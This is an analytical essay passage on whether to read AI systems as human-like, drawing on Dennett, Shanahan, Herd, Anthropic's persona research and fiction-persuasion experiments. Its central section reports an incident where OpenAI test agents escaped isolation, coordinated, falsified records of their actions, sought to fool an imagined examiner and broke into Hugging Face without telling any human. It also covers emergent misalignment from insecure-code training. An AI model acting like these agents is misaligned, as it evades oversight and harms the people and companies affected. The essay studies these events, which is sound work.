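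In *Are we really still beating up on group selectionism here, Eliezer?*, a reader argues that the small groups also support the theory, since the population stayed low and it doesn't matter how that happened. Someone replies that the original theory was about genes that harm the individual and help the group, and that eating somebody else's young doesn't harm the eater.

The cannibalism was also less surprising than Yudkowsky makes it sound, because flour beetles ordinarily eat each other's eggs. And his explanation of why the biologists went wrong is a guess. He thinks they wanted nature to be harmonious, but some of his readers suggested that they started from the observation that elephants and lions have few young at a time. George Williams, a leading critic of the theory, showed that such cases closely match what is best for the individual parent.

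Wade's experiment still supports a narrower lesson. Selecting for a simple target, fewer adults, produced a solution that most people wouldn't have thought of. Someone who trains an AI to reach a target should be ready for the same kind of surprise. But biologists became much better at predicting this process once they did the mathematics, so the experiment doesn't show that people can't predict processes unlike themselves.

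### Kindness, malice and conversation

People sometimes expect AI to be kinder than it is, as some biologists did with natural selection. Quillette's *Irrational AI-nxiety* (2017) points out that aggression is a sophisticated mental mechanism that took thousands or millions of years to evolve, so intelligence doesn't automatically bring it. The article then predicts that AIs will be like dogs, because people bred dogs to serve them and will make AIs for the same purpose. But a dog's devotion is also a sophisticated mechanism, and breeders developed it from wolves, which already lived in families and cooperated with each other. AI developers have no comparable starting point, except perhaps human writing.

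Other people expect AIs to be malicious. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that a superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, yet they reject the argument that AIs will want revenge for working without pay. An AI can be highly intelligent without having whatever makes people resent unfairness. It would be more reasonable to expect human vices in aliens. *The Selfish Machine* explains that aliens almost certainly arose through natural selection, which is ruthlessly competitive, so they may well be selfish and hungry for power. An AI without that history might still be dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to be indifferent to people and to kill them as a side effect of doing something else.

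People can also mistake fluent speech for proof of a human inner life, even if they expect neither kindness nor malice from an AI. Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London and Google DeepMind, has written several papers about how to avoid this mistake. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), he imagines typing "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and getting the reply "Neil Armstrong". Shanahan says the user has really asked which words are likely to come next, given the vast amount of text that people have written. The model can complete a sentence about Frodo going home to the Shire in the same way, though Frodo never existed. People naturally say that the model "knows" who walked on the Moon, as they might say that a watch "thinks" it is still winter time. Shanahan doesn't mind this as long as they remember that it is shorthand.

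Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds give a better example in *Role play with large language models* (2023). In the game of twenty questions, a human player thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot may say it has thought of an object when it hasn't settled on one. It keeps its answers consistent, and when the user gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If the user regenerates the last reply, it may name a different object. A chatbot that writes private notes before it replies could choose an object and keep to it, so people would need to check each system separately. Similarly, a chatbot may apologise only because that is what people usually write after a complaint.

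This doesn't prove that nothing resembling thought goes on inside the model. "It only predicts words" describes the model's task, and doing it well might require very elaborate machinery. Nor does it make chatbots harmless. Shanahan and his colleagues warn that if a chatbot can send emails or spend money, it could do as much damage playing a character who fears for its life as a person who really had that fear.

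### Does a dangerous machine have to feel anything?

In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, the technology writer Venkatesh Rao accepts that AI carries ordinary risks, such as killer drones or trading programs that lose billions. But he thinks special fears of AI make as little sense as fear of ghosts. They depend, he argues, on words like "intelligence", "intention" and "consciousness", which people barely understand when they apply them to themselves, and adding "super" to these words doesn't make them clearer.

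Rao rightly criticizes people who see that a program looks further ahead at the game of Go than any human and conclude that intelligence in general can be increased in the same way. He replies that, by that measure, a printed bus timetable arguably thinks a thousand moves ahead.

Rao then argues that "superintelligent" can describe a thing only if there is something it is like to be that thing, as the philosopher Thomas Nagel said of bats. A baby's sensations come from a real world, and the baby gradually learns to tell itself apart from the rest of it. Rao thinks a system trained on text and pictures from the internet can't learn this, because the internet is a junk heap that isn't about anything in the way a baby's visual field is. He concludes that a superintelligent GPT-3, a language model of the time, makes no more sense than the "superintelligent shade of the color blue" in Douglas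 Adams's comic novels.

A machine can act like a determined opponent without having feelings. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is a useful example because its programmers understood all its code. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that it had no passion for chess and no wish to prove itself. A human player without either would be badly handicapped, but Deep Blue didn't need them. Whatever Kasparov did, it searched for a reply that would beat him, and an opponent who said it wanted to win would mean only that. The same would be true of a machine that searched for commands to switch off parts of a power grid instead of chess moves.

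Rao could answer that chess is a closed world, and that a program wrecking a power grid is an ordinary engineering risk, like a bridge collapsing. Perhaps the word "special" doesn't add much. But unlike a bridge, a program that searches for ways round obstacles may treat the people trying to stop it as one more obstacle. Engineers would have to plan for that whether or not the program felt anything.

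Rao concedes that an AI trained in a robot body, or on more structured experience, might eventually deserve special attention. He considers this about as likely as discovering that ghosts are real. A LessWrong user asked him whether he meant that nobody would ever build such an AI, that it wouldn't want to crush humanity, or that it wouldn't be able to. Each claim would need its own argument, and none of them follows from the meaning of "intelligence".

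He also expected training on internet data to produce, at best, something dreamlike and incoherent, a view that has aged badly. Anthropic trained Claude on more than scraped text, but its translation of Bun was coherent. Sumner could judge the translation and count its faults without knowing whether Claude has subjective experience.

### The opposite mistakes

Kasparov had expected too little of machines. In 1989, after two top grandmasters had lost to chess programs, an interviewer asked him whether a computer would ever be world champion. He answered, "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" He added that intelligence included intuition and imagination, and asked whether anyone could picture a machine writing a novel or conducting the interview.

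In February 1996, Deep Blue offered Garry Kasparov a pawn in their first game, which he later called "a wonderful and extremely human move". He hadn't thought a computer could see how the sacrifice would affect his position in the long run. He lost the game but won the match, and decided that he had a few years left before a computer could beat him, but Deep Blue did so the following year.

Yudkowsky and Soares use Kasparov as their main example of mechanomorphism. They guess that he pictured a chess machine as a human player with the intuition removed, leaving only the logical moves. Deep Blue did lack his intuition and judged each position crudely, but it searched so far ahead that it found moves that looked inspired. They compare Kasparov's mistake to expecting a robot arm to be weak because it has no blood. But he was partly right, since today's best chess programs combine search with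 a neural network that judges positions at a glance, and they play worse without it.

Mechanomorphism can also make AI look dangerous for a bad reason. Some people imagine an AI that destroys humanity because it follows an instruction without realising that people wanted something else. Yudkowsky and Soares say this treats the AI like a runaway lawnmower. They think an AI skilled enough to be that dangerous would know what people meant, and they worry that it wouldn't care.

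Scientists who study animals had a similar argument much earlier. The primatologist Frans de Waal used the word "anthropodenial" for a refusal to see humanlike traits in animals, or animal traits in ourselves. *Are We in Anthropodenial?* (1997) describes Georgia, a chimpanzee who would fill her mouth with water when she saw visitors coming, then mingle with the other chimpanzees, sometimes for minutes, until the visitors were close enough to spray. A scientist can describe this without mentioning any intention to surprise the visitors, but the description will be clumsy and may predict her behaviour less well. De Waal argued that when closely related species behave alike, the simplest explanation is usually that similar mental processes cause the behaviour.

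This is Yudkowsky's argument about shared adaptations, applied to a case where it favours anthropomorphism. Georgia and her visitors inherited much of their brains from the same ancestors. Claude and its users didn't, so de Waal's reasoning can't simply be extended to chatbots. But his warning is still relevant, because refusing humanlike descriptions can also lead to bad predictions.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner identified another mistake, which he called "anthropofabulation". People judge other minds against an exaggerated picture of their own. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, he applies this to neural networks, which critics often fault for failings that people share. For example, critics complain that a network can't reliably explain how it reached a decision, but people are not very good at this either. In a 1977 study, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson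 asked shoppers to choose the best of several identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but they explained their choice by its quality and nobody mentioned its position. If a chatbot gave a false explanation like that, many people would take it as proof that it doesn't really think.

A fair comparison would give the human and the machine the same task and mark both by the same rules. Even then, a similar score wouldn't mean they had reached it in the same way, as Deep Blue showed.

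People who reject every human assumption about AI can still make unsupported predictions about it. Suppose two engineers disagree about whether an AI agent will let people switch it off. One says it will resist because nobody wants to die, and the other says it won't because a program has no wish to live. The second engineer has avoided anthropomorphism but has no better evidence than the first. The agent's behaviour could depend on whether being switched off would stop it from finishing its task, what its training rewarded, and perhaps how many stories in its training text were about machines that fought back.

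In 2006, Yudkowsky advised AI researchers to copy civil engineers, who don't need to predict what an arbitrary structure will do because they choose designs they understand. He feared that researchers would instead keep adding algorithms that worked without understanding why they worked. Developers today don't understand most of what goes on inside a large language model, so the two engineers can't settle their disagreement by reading the design. They would have to try switching the agent off, in a test where it could resist without doing harm.

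## The case for reading AI systems as one reads people

An engineer who can't read an agent's design can still ask what it is trying to do and what it knows, as people routinely ask about each other. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, argued that this approach also works for some machines, whether or not they feel anything.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett imagines someone playing against a chess computer who wants to predict its next move. The player could take what Dennett calls the physical stance and work out the move from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. In principle this would give the right move, but nobody could finish the calculation. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that a computer won't answer because it isn't plugged in.

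Someone taking the design stance ignores the physics and assumes that every part does its job. Given a chess computer's program, they can follow its instructions by hand to find the move it will make, provided nothing breaks. Typists likewise expected a bell near the end of the line without knowing what was inside the typewriter. In 1971, Dennett thought the best chess computers were already too complicated for even their designers to predict this way.

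That leaves the intentional stance, in which the player assumes that the computer is trying to win, considers what information it has, and works out its best move from there. Dennett didn't think it mattered whether one calls the computer's information "beliefs" or something more cautious, because the prediction is the same. A player can always refuse to think of the computer this way, he wrote, "and accept its checkmates". The same person might later take the design stance to improve the program, and the physical stance to repair the machine.

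The method works only on a system that has a goal and enough competence to pursue it. It wouldn't help against a machine that moved its pieces at random, even if the machine had warm feelings. Dennett also applied the method to creatures on a distant planet, however unlike humans they might be, and called this "conceptually innocent anthropomorphizing". An observer would assume only that the creatures take in information and act sensibly on it, not that they share human pleasures or weaknesses, as artists assumed when they drew bug-eyed monsters carrying off women.

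This answers part of the charge of anthropomorphism, but the observer still has to find out what the goals are. For the aliens, Dennett relied on natural selection, which would have given them goals that help them survive and reproduce. The rules of chess define the goal. An AI agent has no evolutionary past and, in most of its work, no rule book, so its goals have to come from its training and instructions, and people can easily guess them wrong.

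Dennett called predictions of this kind "very precarious" for other reasons too. The observer may not know what information the machine has, or there may be no single best move. The machine may also be better than the observer at finding good moves. An amateur who plays a modern chess program can predict with confidence that it will win, but not how. The intentional stance might similarly give people a reliable warning about an AI far more capable than they are, but very little detail about what it would do.

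### Dangerous in familiar ways

A warning may be useful even without detail. In *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually*, Seth Herd (2025), who writes about AI safety, lists the properties that make people afraid of advanced AI: it would understand its own situation, pursue goals hard, be good at many things, be difficult to predict, and deceive people. It would also show instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to call for the same means, such as money, information, or freedom from interference. Herd points out that humans already have all these properties and are sometimes dangerous in proportion to their abilities.

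Someone who thinks of AI as a capable stranger already expects most of the items on the list, while someone who thinks of it as a tool has to be persuaded of each one, because tools don't hide things. Herd therefore believes, though only weakly, that comparing AI with people does more good than harm.

Herd also thinks the comparison could be badly misleading. Most people who behave well have instincts that make them care about others, and he thinks these depend on elaborate inborn mechanisms. He says the mechanisms are weak or absent in 5–10% of people and in every AI built or conceived so far. Politeness may therefore be a less reliable sign of harmlessness in an AI than in a colleague. Herd doubts that training an AI to act well or to understand ethics would be enough. He suggests telling the public that AI will probably become more like humans in having goals and solving problems independently,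 "but missing our prosocial instincts".

That picture is hard to keep in mind because listeners have to use their skill at reading people without assuming kindness, as they usually do. Barrett and Keil's participants said that God could attend to everything at once, then imagined him doing one thing after another. Herd's listeners might likewise agree that an AI has no fellow feeling and still trust it because it sounds considerate.

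One of Herd's commenters worried that human-likeness might reassure the public instead of alarming it. Some people have already fallen in love with a chatbot or made it their best friend, and more human-like agents could make this more common. "Love is blind", the commenter wrote. Another commenter expected the opposite, and imagined the reaction if a chatbot that threatened its users were a robot in their house. Herd replied that both would happen. Some people would be blinded by love, while others would notice their agents doing strange things or worry about their jobs. He expected more thought and evidence to push the average person closer to the truth, but he had no data on this. The public's reaction probably depends a lot on which AIs people meet, because a companion that never has to choose between its user and some other goal shows very little of what is on Herd's list.

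In the same discussion, one commenter blamed genocide and slavery on false beliefs rather than psychopathy. Herd thought both played a part, as did ordinary people who know better but go along with their peers because resisting would endanger their families. Someone replied that a language model has nothing like a peer group, which might make it safer in this respect. In July 2026, this turned out to be wrong about a group of OpenAI's agents.

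### A character made from human writing

Yudkowsky's argument about shared evolved machinery gives no reason to expect an AI to be like a person, but language models have another connection to people because they learn from what people write. *The Persona Selection Model*, by Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), explains how this could produce something human-like.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to continue all sorts of text. Suppose that in a story, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story well, the model has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. After learning to do this for millions of texts, it can produce many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AIs. In the second stage, developers train it on conversations between a user and an assistant so that it plays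 one character, the Assistant. Part of this is character training, which RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* (2026) defines as training that shapes a model's traits, values and manner. Researchers had published little about it by mid-2026.

Shanahan and his colleagues used the idea of role play to warn against taking a chatbot's words at face value. Marks and colleagues accept the idea but recommend more anthropomorphism. They think it risky to attribute beliefs and goals to the model, which is like an author, but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, just as a reader can discuss what a character like David wants. Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a shorter version of the argument, adds that human-like behaviour seems to be the default and that the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant that lacked it.

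Some of the best evidence comes from experiments in which training a model to do one thing changed how it did others. Researchers trained models to answer simple programming requests with insecure code. The models then began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world, though nothing in the training mentioned either. This makes sense if the training examples indicate what kind of character the model is playing, since somebody who slips security holes into other people's programs is more likely than average to be malicious. When the researchers changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code, the change in the models' other behavior disappeared. The code was the same, but providing it on request suggests an obliging character instead of a spiteful one. In another experiment, models trained to use old-fashioned names for birds also stated that the United States has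 38 states, as it did in the 1880s.

Other researchers studied the models' internal activity. Wang and others found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that became stronger when training made the model misbehave. The same pattern appeared when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters. Artificially strengthening the pattern made the model behave worse and suppressing it made the model behave better, so the pattern contributed to the misbehaviour. Lu and others found that a pattern marking the Assistant's character exists before the second stage of training, when it seems to stand for helpful, professional humans.

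These studies measured how traits go together in a model, and whether it uses the same internal patterns for the Assistant as for people in stories. None of the experiments that Marks and colleagues describe tested whether people predict an AI better by treating it as a person than by using another method. Several results were surprising, and the theory explains them after the fact. Marks and colleagues also warn that patterns left over from the first stage of training may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

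They discuss behaviour that doesn't look human. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it worked out privately that this was right, told the user it was wrong, and then apologised and said it was right. They suspect that the model was trying to play a knowledgeable assistant and playing it badly, like an actor with contradictory stage directions. That may be true, but the theory is hard to refute if any inhuman behaviour can be explained as a badly played role. Dennett noticed that we treat each other in the same way. When a prediction about someone fails, we suppose that he didn't hear, or didn't know, long before we doubt that he is rational.

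A coin-flip experiment gave a more awkward result. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user offers it one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip, and stops just before the result. Heads meant a probability problem, which the model tends to prefer, and tails meant helping to poison a city. A neutral predictor should give each result about 50%, and the model roughly did so after only the first stage of training. The finished model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, and the effect held across 50 variants. But the model was completing the user's message, so the Assistant wasn't supposed to be speaking. Either the character's preferences affect everything the model writes, or the model has acquired preferences of its own.

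If the model can do things that no character intends, reading the character isn't enough. Marks and colleagues give an invented example in which a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might learn to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up, and Bob would be telling the truth. The user is deceived either way, but someone looking for signs that the character is lying would find none in Bob.

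They expect that much more second-stage training could make models less like characters, because a model would have more chance to learn ways of pursuing goals that don't come from human writing. Such training grew considerably during 2025, and their impression was that the theory worked at least as well at the end of the year as before, though they admit this could change.

### Twelve hundred agents and an imaginary examiner

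In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well tens of thousands of AI agents could exploit software flaws. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 of those then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, two from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

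The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to do in the intended way. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with one of these tasks left a request for help where others could see it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By 13 July the agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and had developed customs for replying, dividing up work, and objecting to each other's plans. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it discovered the others.

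Within hours the agents had worked out the answers to the test, but they didn't submit them. They had read a paper about the test and concluded that an examiner would check the record of their work and reject any answer they hadn't reached in the approved way. They spent days looking for a way to fool this examiner. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI used no such check, and any agent could have received full marks by submitting its answer.

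Someone who knew every line of OpenAI's scoring software, but ignored what the agents believed, would have expected them to submit their answers and stop. Instead, the agents acted on a false belief, much like a woman who searches her car for a key that is lying on the path behind her. In this case, the intentional stance works better than accurate knowledge of the scoring software.

The belief also explains the break-in. Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

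| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To gain shared resources or access | 66 |
| To see what they could find | 44 |
| Because another agent assigned the work | 25 |
| To restart the program in their task | 25 |
| To help their peers or the group | 21 |

About 60% mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and about 30% wanted solutions or other agents' records, though the two motives were often hard to separate.

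GPT-5.6 Sol made these classifications, and the investigators didn't have time to check them in detail. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol made up about 5% of the attackers, and it often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. The classifications also rest on the agents' private notes, which could be wrong about the agents' reasons. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, for example, sincerely explained their choice of stockings by a quality that made no difference.

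### Comrades or test-takers?

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, described the agents as a series of secret AI "civilizations" that started, died out and rose again. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) attributes the appeal of this picture to how easy it is to understand, since the agents wrote in English and looked like people talking. A critique published by the Brussels university VUB describes Patel's account as sounding like science fiction brought to life. At the other extreme, security sceptics saw little more than a badly sealed test with careless permissions, as Rao points out in *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident*.

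The sceptics' description could be correct and still leave out what the agents did once they were loose. In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, Sean Goedecke thinks the best way to predict that behaviour is to regard the agents as broadly human-like. He contrasts this with calling them "stochastic parrots", a phrase the linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors coined for systems that string words together by probability without understanding them. Goedecke accepts that both descriptions fit the facts, but he says the parrot description needs a new theory for each thing the agents did together, while the human-like one explains all of it immediately.

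Goedecke mentions agents that let others persuade them to sacrifice themselves, and agents that worked on projects that brought them no immediate benefit. Some became planners and others carried out the plans, and a few argued or refused. He argues that describing agents this way doesn't require a claim about consciousness, any more than saying that Amazon wants something does. Someone who asks why the chess program Stockfish made a move learns more from "it's trying to protect its king" than from "it's multiplying numbers".

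The Stockfish example supports less than he wants. Like Dennett's chess computer, it shows that attributing goals to a system helps predict what it does, but protecting a king doesn't make Stockfish human-like. The stronger claim would need examples of the agents doing things that make sense for people and don't follow simply from wanting to pass a test.

The investigators' main finding about motives doesn't meet that standard. Nearly all the agents in the sample wanted information about the scorer, and only 21 joined the attack partly to help others. They wanted high marks, where a human hacker might want money or fame. One could reach the same conclusion from the design stance, by knowing that developers train agents to score well on tests.

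The sacrifices are better evidence, though the agents gave up less than the word suggests. The coordinators looked for volunteers among agents that had little working time left, or that had already seen an answer in a way they thought would disqualify them. One agent with plenty of time left hesitated because ending its run would throw away its chance. It then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another promised to take part in an experiment, tried to put it off for two hours, and gave in when a third agent pressed it to keep its word. The agent that first proposed one of these risky experiments backed out of its attempt because it decided the danger to its task was too great.

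Once these agents thought they had failed, they preferred helping to doing nothing, a preference that an agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to have. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents generally shared discoveries freely and made little attempt to free-ride on each other's work. But a researcher told them that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. They couldn't investigate this, and OpenAI removed some details of the main model's training from their report. The agents' cooperation may have come from human writing, from training to collaborate, or from both.

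The peer group that Herd's commenter had ruled out seems to have influenced the agents much as Herd said peers influence people. More than 90% of the 533 agents active during the attack quickly joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue", one wrote. At least one agent refused altogether. Another asked the group whether it could email the owner of a dataset to request access, and dropped the idea when told that this would be manipulating a real person. The group was breaking into a company at the time, but groups of people can be just as inconsistent.

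In other ways they were not much like people. One agent proposed a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. None of them told a human what was going on. A search of the records found between three and six agents that considered it, and some of those saw no easy way to do it. If each of 1,200 people had a 1% chance of reporting such a scheme, independently of the others, the chance that nobody would is 0.99^1,200, or about 1 in 170,000. The agents weren't independent, because about 95% of them were copies of a single model. If one copy didn't think of reporting, the next one probably wouldn't either. Anyone who pictures the agents as a crowd of 1,200 people will expect much more variety of character than they had.

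### Predicted or explained?

Human behaviour is so varied that almost any action is easy to explain afterwards by comparison with people. People cooperate with strangers and also leave work to others, so if the agents had ignored each other's requests for help, someone could have called that human too.

Yudkowsky's practice of counting evidence in bits gives a way to measure this. An event favours one view over another only if it was more likely under the first. Suppose that before July, someone who saw agents as human-like had given a 50% chance that isolated agents would work together if they found each other, and someone who saw them as parrots had given 10%. Cooperation would then multiply the odds in favour of the human-like view by five, or a little over two bits. But if the second person had thought that a parrot trained on human text would copy teamwork, and had said 40%, the odds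 would rise by only a quarter, or about a third of a bit.

Goedecke replies to the second person that anyone who expects parrots to act like humans has unknowingly taken the human-like side. This settles the argument by redefining it, because if both sides expect a model to behave like the people whose writing it learned from, they will make the same predictions and disagree only about what to call it.

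He also claims that his side arguably predicted coordinated, self-sacrificing agents as early as 2009, while the other side was mocking the idea of working agents in April 2025. He admits in a footnote that this is partly unfair, since being wrong about what AI can do isn't the same as being wrong about whether it is human-like. A general forecast of cooperation also doesn't specify when it would happen, how many agents would join or what they would want.

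Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, already took the danger of AI seriously and was well placed to make a more exact forecast. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists what she got wrong when the investigation began. She had imagined a few agents escaping separately, and thought that reports of agents leaving each other notes might be a misunderstanding. She hadn't expected them to make sacrifices for each other, or to put so much effort into falsifying the records of their actions. She had also assumed that they attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers.

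The agents already had the answers and believed in an examiner who would reject them, as the investigators learned by reading the agents' messages and notes. An observer needed to know this, as well as that the agents wanted to pass, to identify their main motive. It wasn't to steal the answers, which is what most people would guess about a cheat, though 89 of the 100 agents did show some interest in solutions or earlier attempts.

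Herd's 2025 list did rather better, because he claimed less. He expected capable agents to pursue goals hard, deceive, and collect means useful for many ends. Of the 100 attackers, 66 wanted resources or access that the group could share. He also predicted that agents would draw wrong conclusions and therefore pursue their goals in strange ways, which describes the imaginary examiner quite well. But he gave no probabilities, and someone who had never thought of AI as human-like could have reached much of the list by asking what helps an agent achieve almost any goal.

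Dennett's advice about turning the knobs suggests how to get a real prediction. OpenAI could repeat the test in a properly sealed network and truthfully convince half the agents that nothing will read the record of their work. If fear of an examiner drove the agents, that half should submit their answers and stop. The researchers could then give some agents a full mark at the start and see whether they still help the others. An agent with something like loyalty would keep helping, while one that only wants to pass would have no reason to. The result would apply only to the model tested, because the one that did most of the damage in July is no longer available, even to OpenAI's researchers.

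## What experiments show about stories and beliefs

Psychologists can test how stories affect people more easily than anyone can test why AI agents help each other. Most of their experiments concern topics such as oceans and toothbrushes rather than AI, but they are directly relevant to Yudkowsky's complaint that people rely on remembered fiction instead of thinking for themselves.

### The largest ocean in the world

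For *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) ran three experiments in which people read short stories and then took a general knowledge test. The stories contained true and false statements about the real world. *Facts from Fiction* (Houts, 2021), a thesis that adapted the same stories, explains that each statement had three versions. In the true version, a character might say she had sailed across the Pacific, the largest ocean in the world. The false version named the Atlantic instead, and the neutral version didn't name the ocean. The neutral version shows how people answer when the story neither helps nor misleads them.

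Readers gave more correct answers after the true versions and more wrong answers after the false ones. This happened with well-known facts as well as obscure ones, and reading the stories more than once made the effect stronger. People were aware they were using the stories to answer. But reading a story made them more likely to believe they had known its "facts" before the experiment, even when these were wrong answers that people rarely gave without reading it.

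A later experiment indicates the size of the effect. Houghton, Poirier and Klin (2022, *Credible narrators and misinformed readers*) gave 72 students two stories containing 24 such statements, then asked them about each fact and told them not to guess.

| Version in the story | Students gave the story's wrong answer | Students gave the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3.5% | 51.4% |
| Neutral | 4.6% | 30.6% |
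| False | 36.5% | 21.2% |

The false version raised the share of wrong answers by 32 percentage points but lowered the share of correct ones by only 9. In most cases, then, the story gave a wrong answer to students who wouldn't have known the correct one anyway.

Prior knowledge didn't protect people in *Creating illusions of knowledge* (2013), where they took a test before reading the stories. The false statements misled them just as much about facts they had known as about facts they hadn't, even when they had answered correctly with the highest confidence. The table fits this result. Students knew about 31% of the answers without help from the story. If the false version misled them equally about everything, about 31% of those 32 points, or 10 points, should have come from correct answers. The actual loss was 9 points.

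The students in the 2022 experiment paid some attention to who was speaking. They repeated 41% of the errors made by a narrator with an excellent memory and 32% of those made by a forgetful one. In a second experiment, with 52 students, the researchers sharpened the contrast between the narrators, and the figures were 53% and 39%. Both narrators were imaginary, so a novelist can make an error more persuasive by making the character who states it an expert. Films about AI usually have such a character, a scientist who explains the machine.

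Houts tried to make narrators unreliable in another way, by starting some stories with two absurd errors, such as the Pilgrims arriving on the *Titanic*. These errors made readers less likely to learn the next statement if it was true, but otherwise had no effect. The errors that readers tended to repeat were subtle ones. If films work the same way, one full of obvious nonsense about computers could lead viewers to dismiss something it gets right.

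### Do warnings help?

*Learning errors from fiction* (Marsh and Fazio, 2006) tested whether people rely less on stories for facts when they know the stories may be wrong, as is often assumed about films. In the first experiment, warning students that the stories might contain errors did not reduce their reliance on them. In the second, everyone was warned, and some of the stories were easy enough for twelve-year-olds. The easier stories should have left readers more attention for checking facts, but they didn't reduce reliance either.

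In the third experiment, students had to press a key whenever they noticed an error. This reduced the number of errors they repeated, but they still repeated about 5% of the errors they had noticed, according to Dreyer (2013) in *Research Bulletin*.

Other remedies have made things worse. In *Ironic Effects of Drawing Attention to Story Errors*, Eslick, Fazio and Marsh (2011) highlighted the phrases that readers needed to check, which made readers more likely to repeat the errors in those phrases.

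The most successful way to keep readers from relying on a story's errors seems to be making them correct the errors as they read. *Reducing reliance on inaccurate information* (Rapp, Hinze and colleagues, 2013) used a 19-page story about a kidnapping in which the characters discuss everyday matters, such as whether seat belts save lives. The researchers had first checked that most students knew the right answers. In the first experiment, 28 students read the story, did puzzles for seven and a half minutes, and then judged whether statements were true in everyday life. They made twice as many mistakes about topics the story had got wrong. In later experiments, students who had to correct the story's errors while reading made far fewer mistakes.

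Hardly anyone corrects the errors in *The Terminator* aloud while watching it. Viewers who tried would need to know the right answers, as these students did about seat belts, but nobody can look up how a superintelligence would behave.

The setting of a story also matters. In *Amazing Stories*, Horton, Rapp and colleagues (2014) put true and false statements into stories, and readers used fewer of the false ones when the story was unrealistic. This is mildly reassuring about science fiction, but the statements were about the ordinary world, which readers could separate from the invented parts. In a film about AI, the AI itself is invented, and viewers may have no other picture of it.

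The false facts were also minor details. *Learning misinformation from fictional sources* points out that readers of a story concentrate on how the events fit together, which may make them less likely to remember such details. The plot depends on a hostile machine, so readers might remember it better than the false fact about the Atlantic, though none of these experiments tested that.

*The Representation of Fictional Information* (Gerrig and Prentice, 1991) found that invented facts affected readers' judgements about the real world but remained partly separate in memory, and called the result a hybrid. This resembles Yudkowsky's description of people who didn't expect Skynet to attack in 1997 but still mentioned it as though it were a precedent.

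The same process helps teachers. Marsh, Butler and Umanath (2012) reviewed laboratory and classroom studies in which fiction helped students learn accurate information. Readers seem to learn what a story tells them whether it is true or false, so the accuracy of what they learn depends on the author.

### Losing oneself in a story

Attitudes are harder to study than facts because there is often no right answer. In four well-known experiments published in 2000, the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock had people read stories, including one about a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. They measured how absorbed readers were, which they called "transportation", by asking, for example, whether readers could picture the events and whether their minds wandered. More absorbed readers held beliefs closer to those the story implied and noticed fewer false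 notes in it.

Green and Brock mostly compared readers who happened to differ in absorption. Someone who already thinks malls are dangerous may find the story more gripping, in which case the belief causes the absorption. The experiments are better evidence that absorption and belief are correlated than that one causes the other.

Markus Appel and Tobias Richter (2007) tested whether the effect lasts. They gave 81 people either a story containing true and false claims about real topics or an unrelated story. The false claims changed readers' beliefs straight away, and the change was larger in people tested two weeks later. One explanation is that people remember a claim but gradually forget that it came from a story. A researcher who tests viewers as they leave the cinema might therefore underestimate how much the film changes their beliefs.

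*Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives on beliefs, attitudes, intentions* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) combined the results of earlier studies to estimate how much stories usually persuade people. It reported correlations (*r*) between exposure to a story and agreement with it, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The last column converts *r* into the chance that a randomly chosen person who was exposed to the story would agree with it more than a randomly chosen person who wasn't. This chance would be 50% if stories had no effect. The conversion assumes groups of equal size and bell-shaped distributions of scores.

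| What the studies measured | Studies | People | *r* | How often the exposed person agrees more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 37 | 7,376 | 0.17 | 60% |
| Attitudes | 40 | 7,132 | 0.19 | 61% |
| Intentions | 28 | 5,211 | 0.17 | 60% |
| Behaviour | 5 | 978 | 0.23 | 63% |

Stories persuade people, but the responses of people given a typical story still overlap a great deal with those of people not given one. The estimated effect on behaviour is the highest, but it comes from only five studies, so the ranking may mean nothing. Results were mixed on whether fiction and fact differ in their effects. Houghton and colleagues mention a 1999 experiment in which a story was just as persuasive when labelled "fiction" as when labelled "news".

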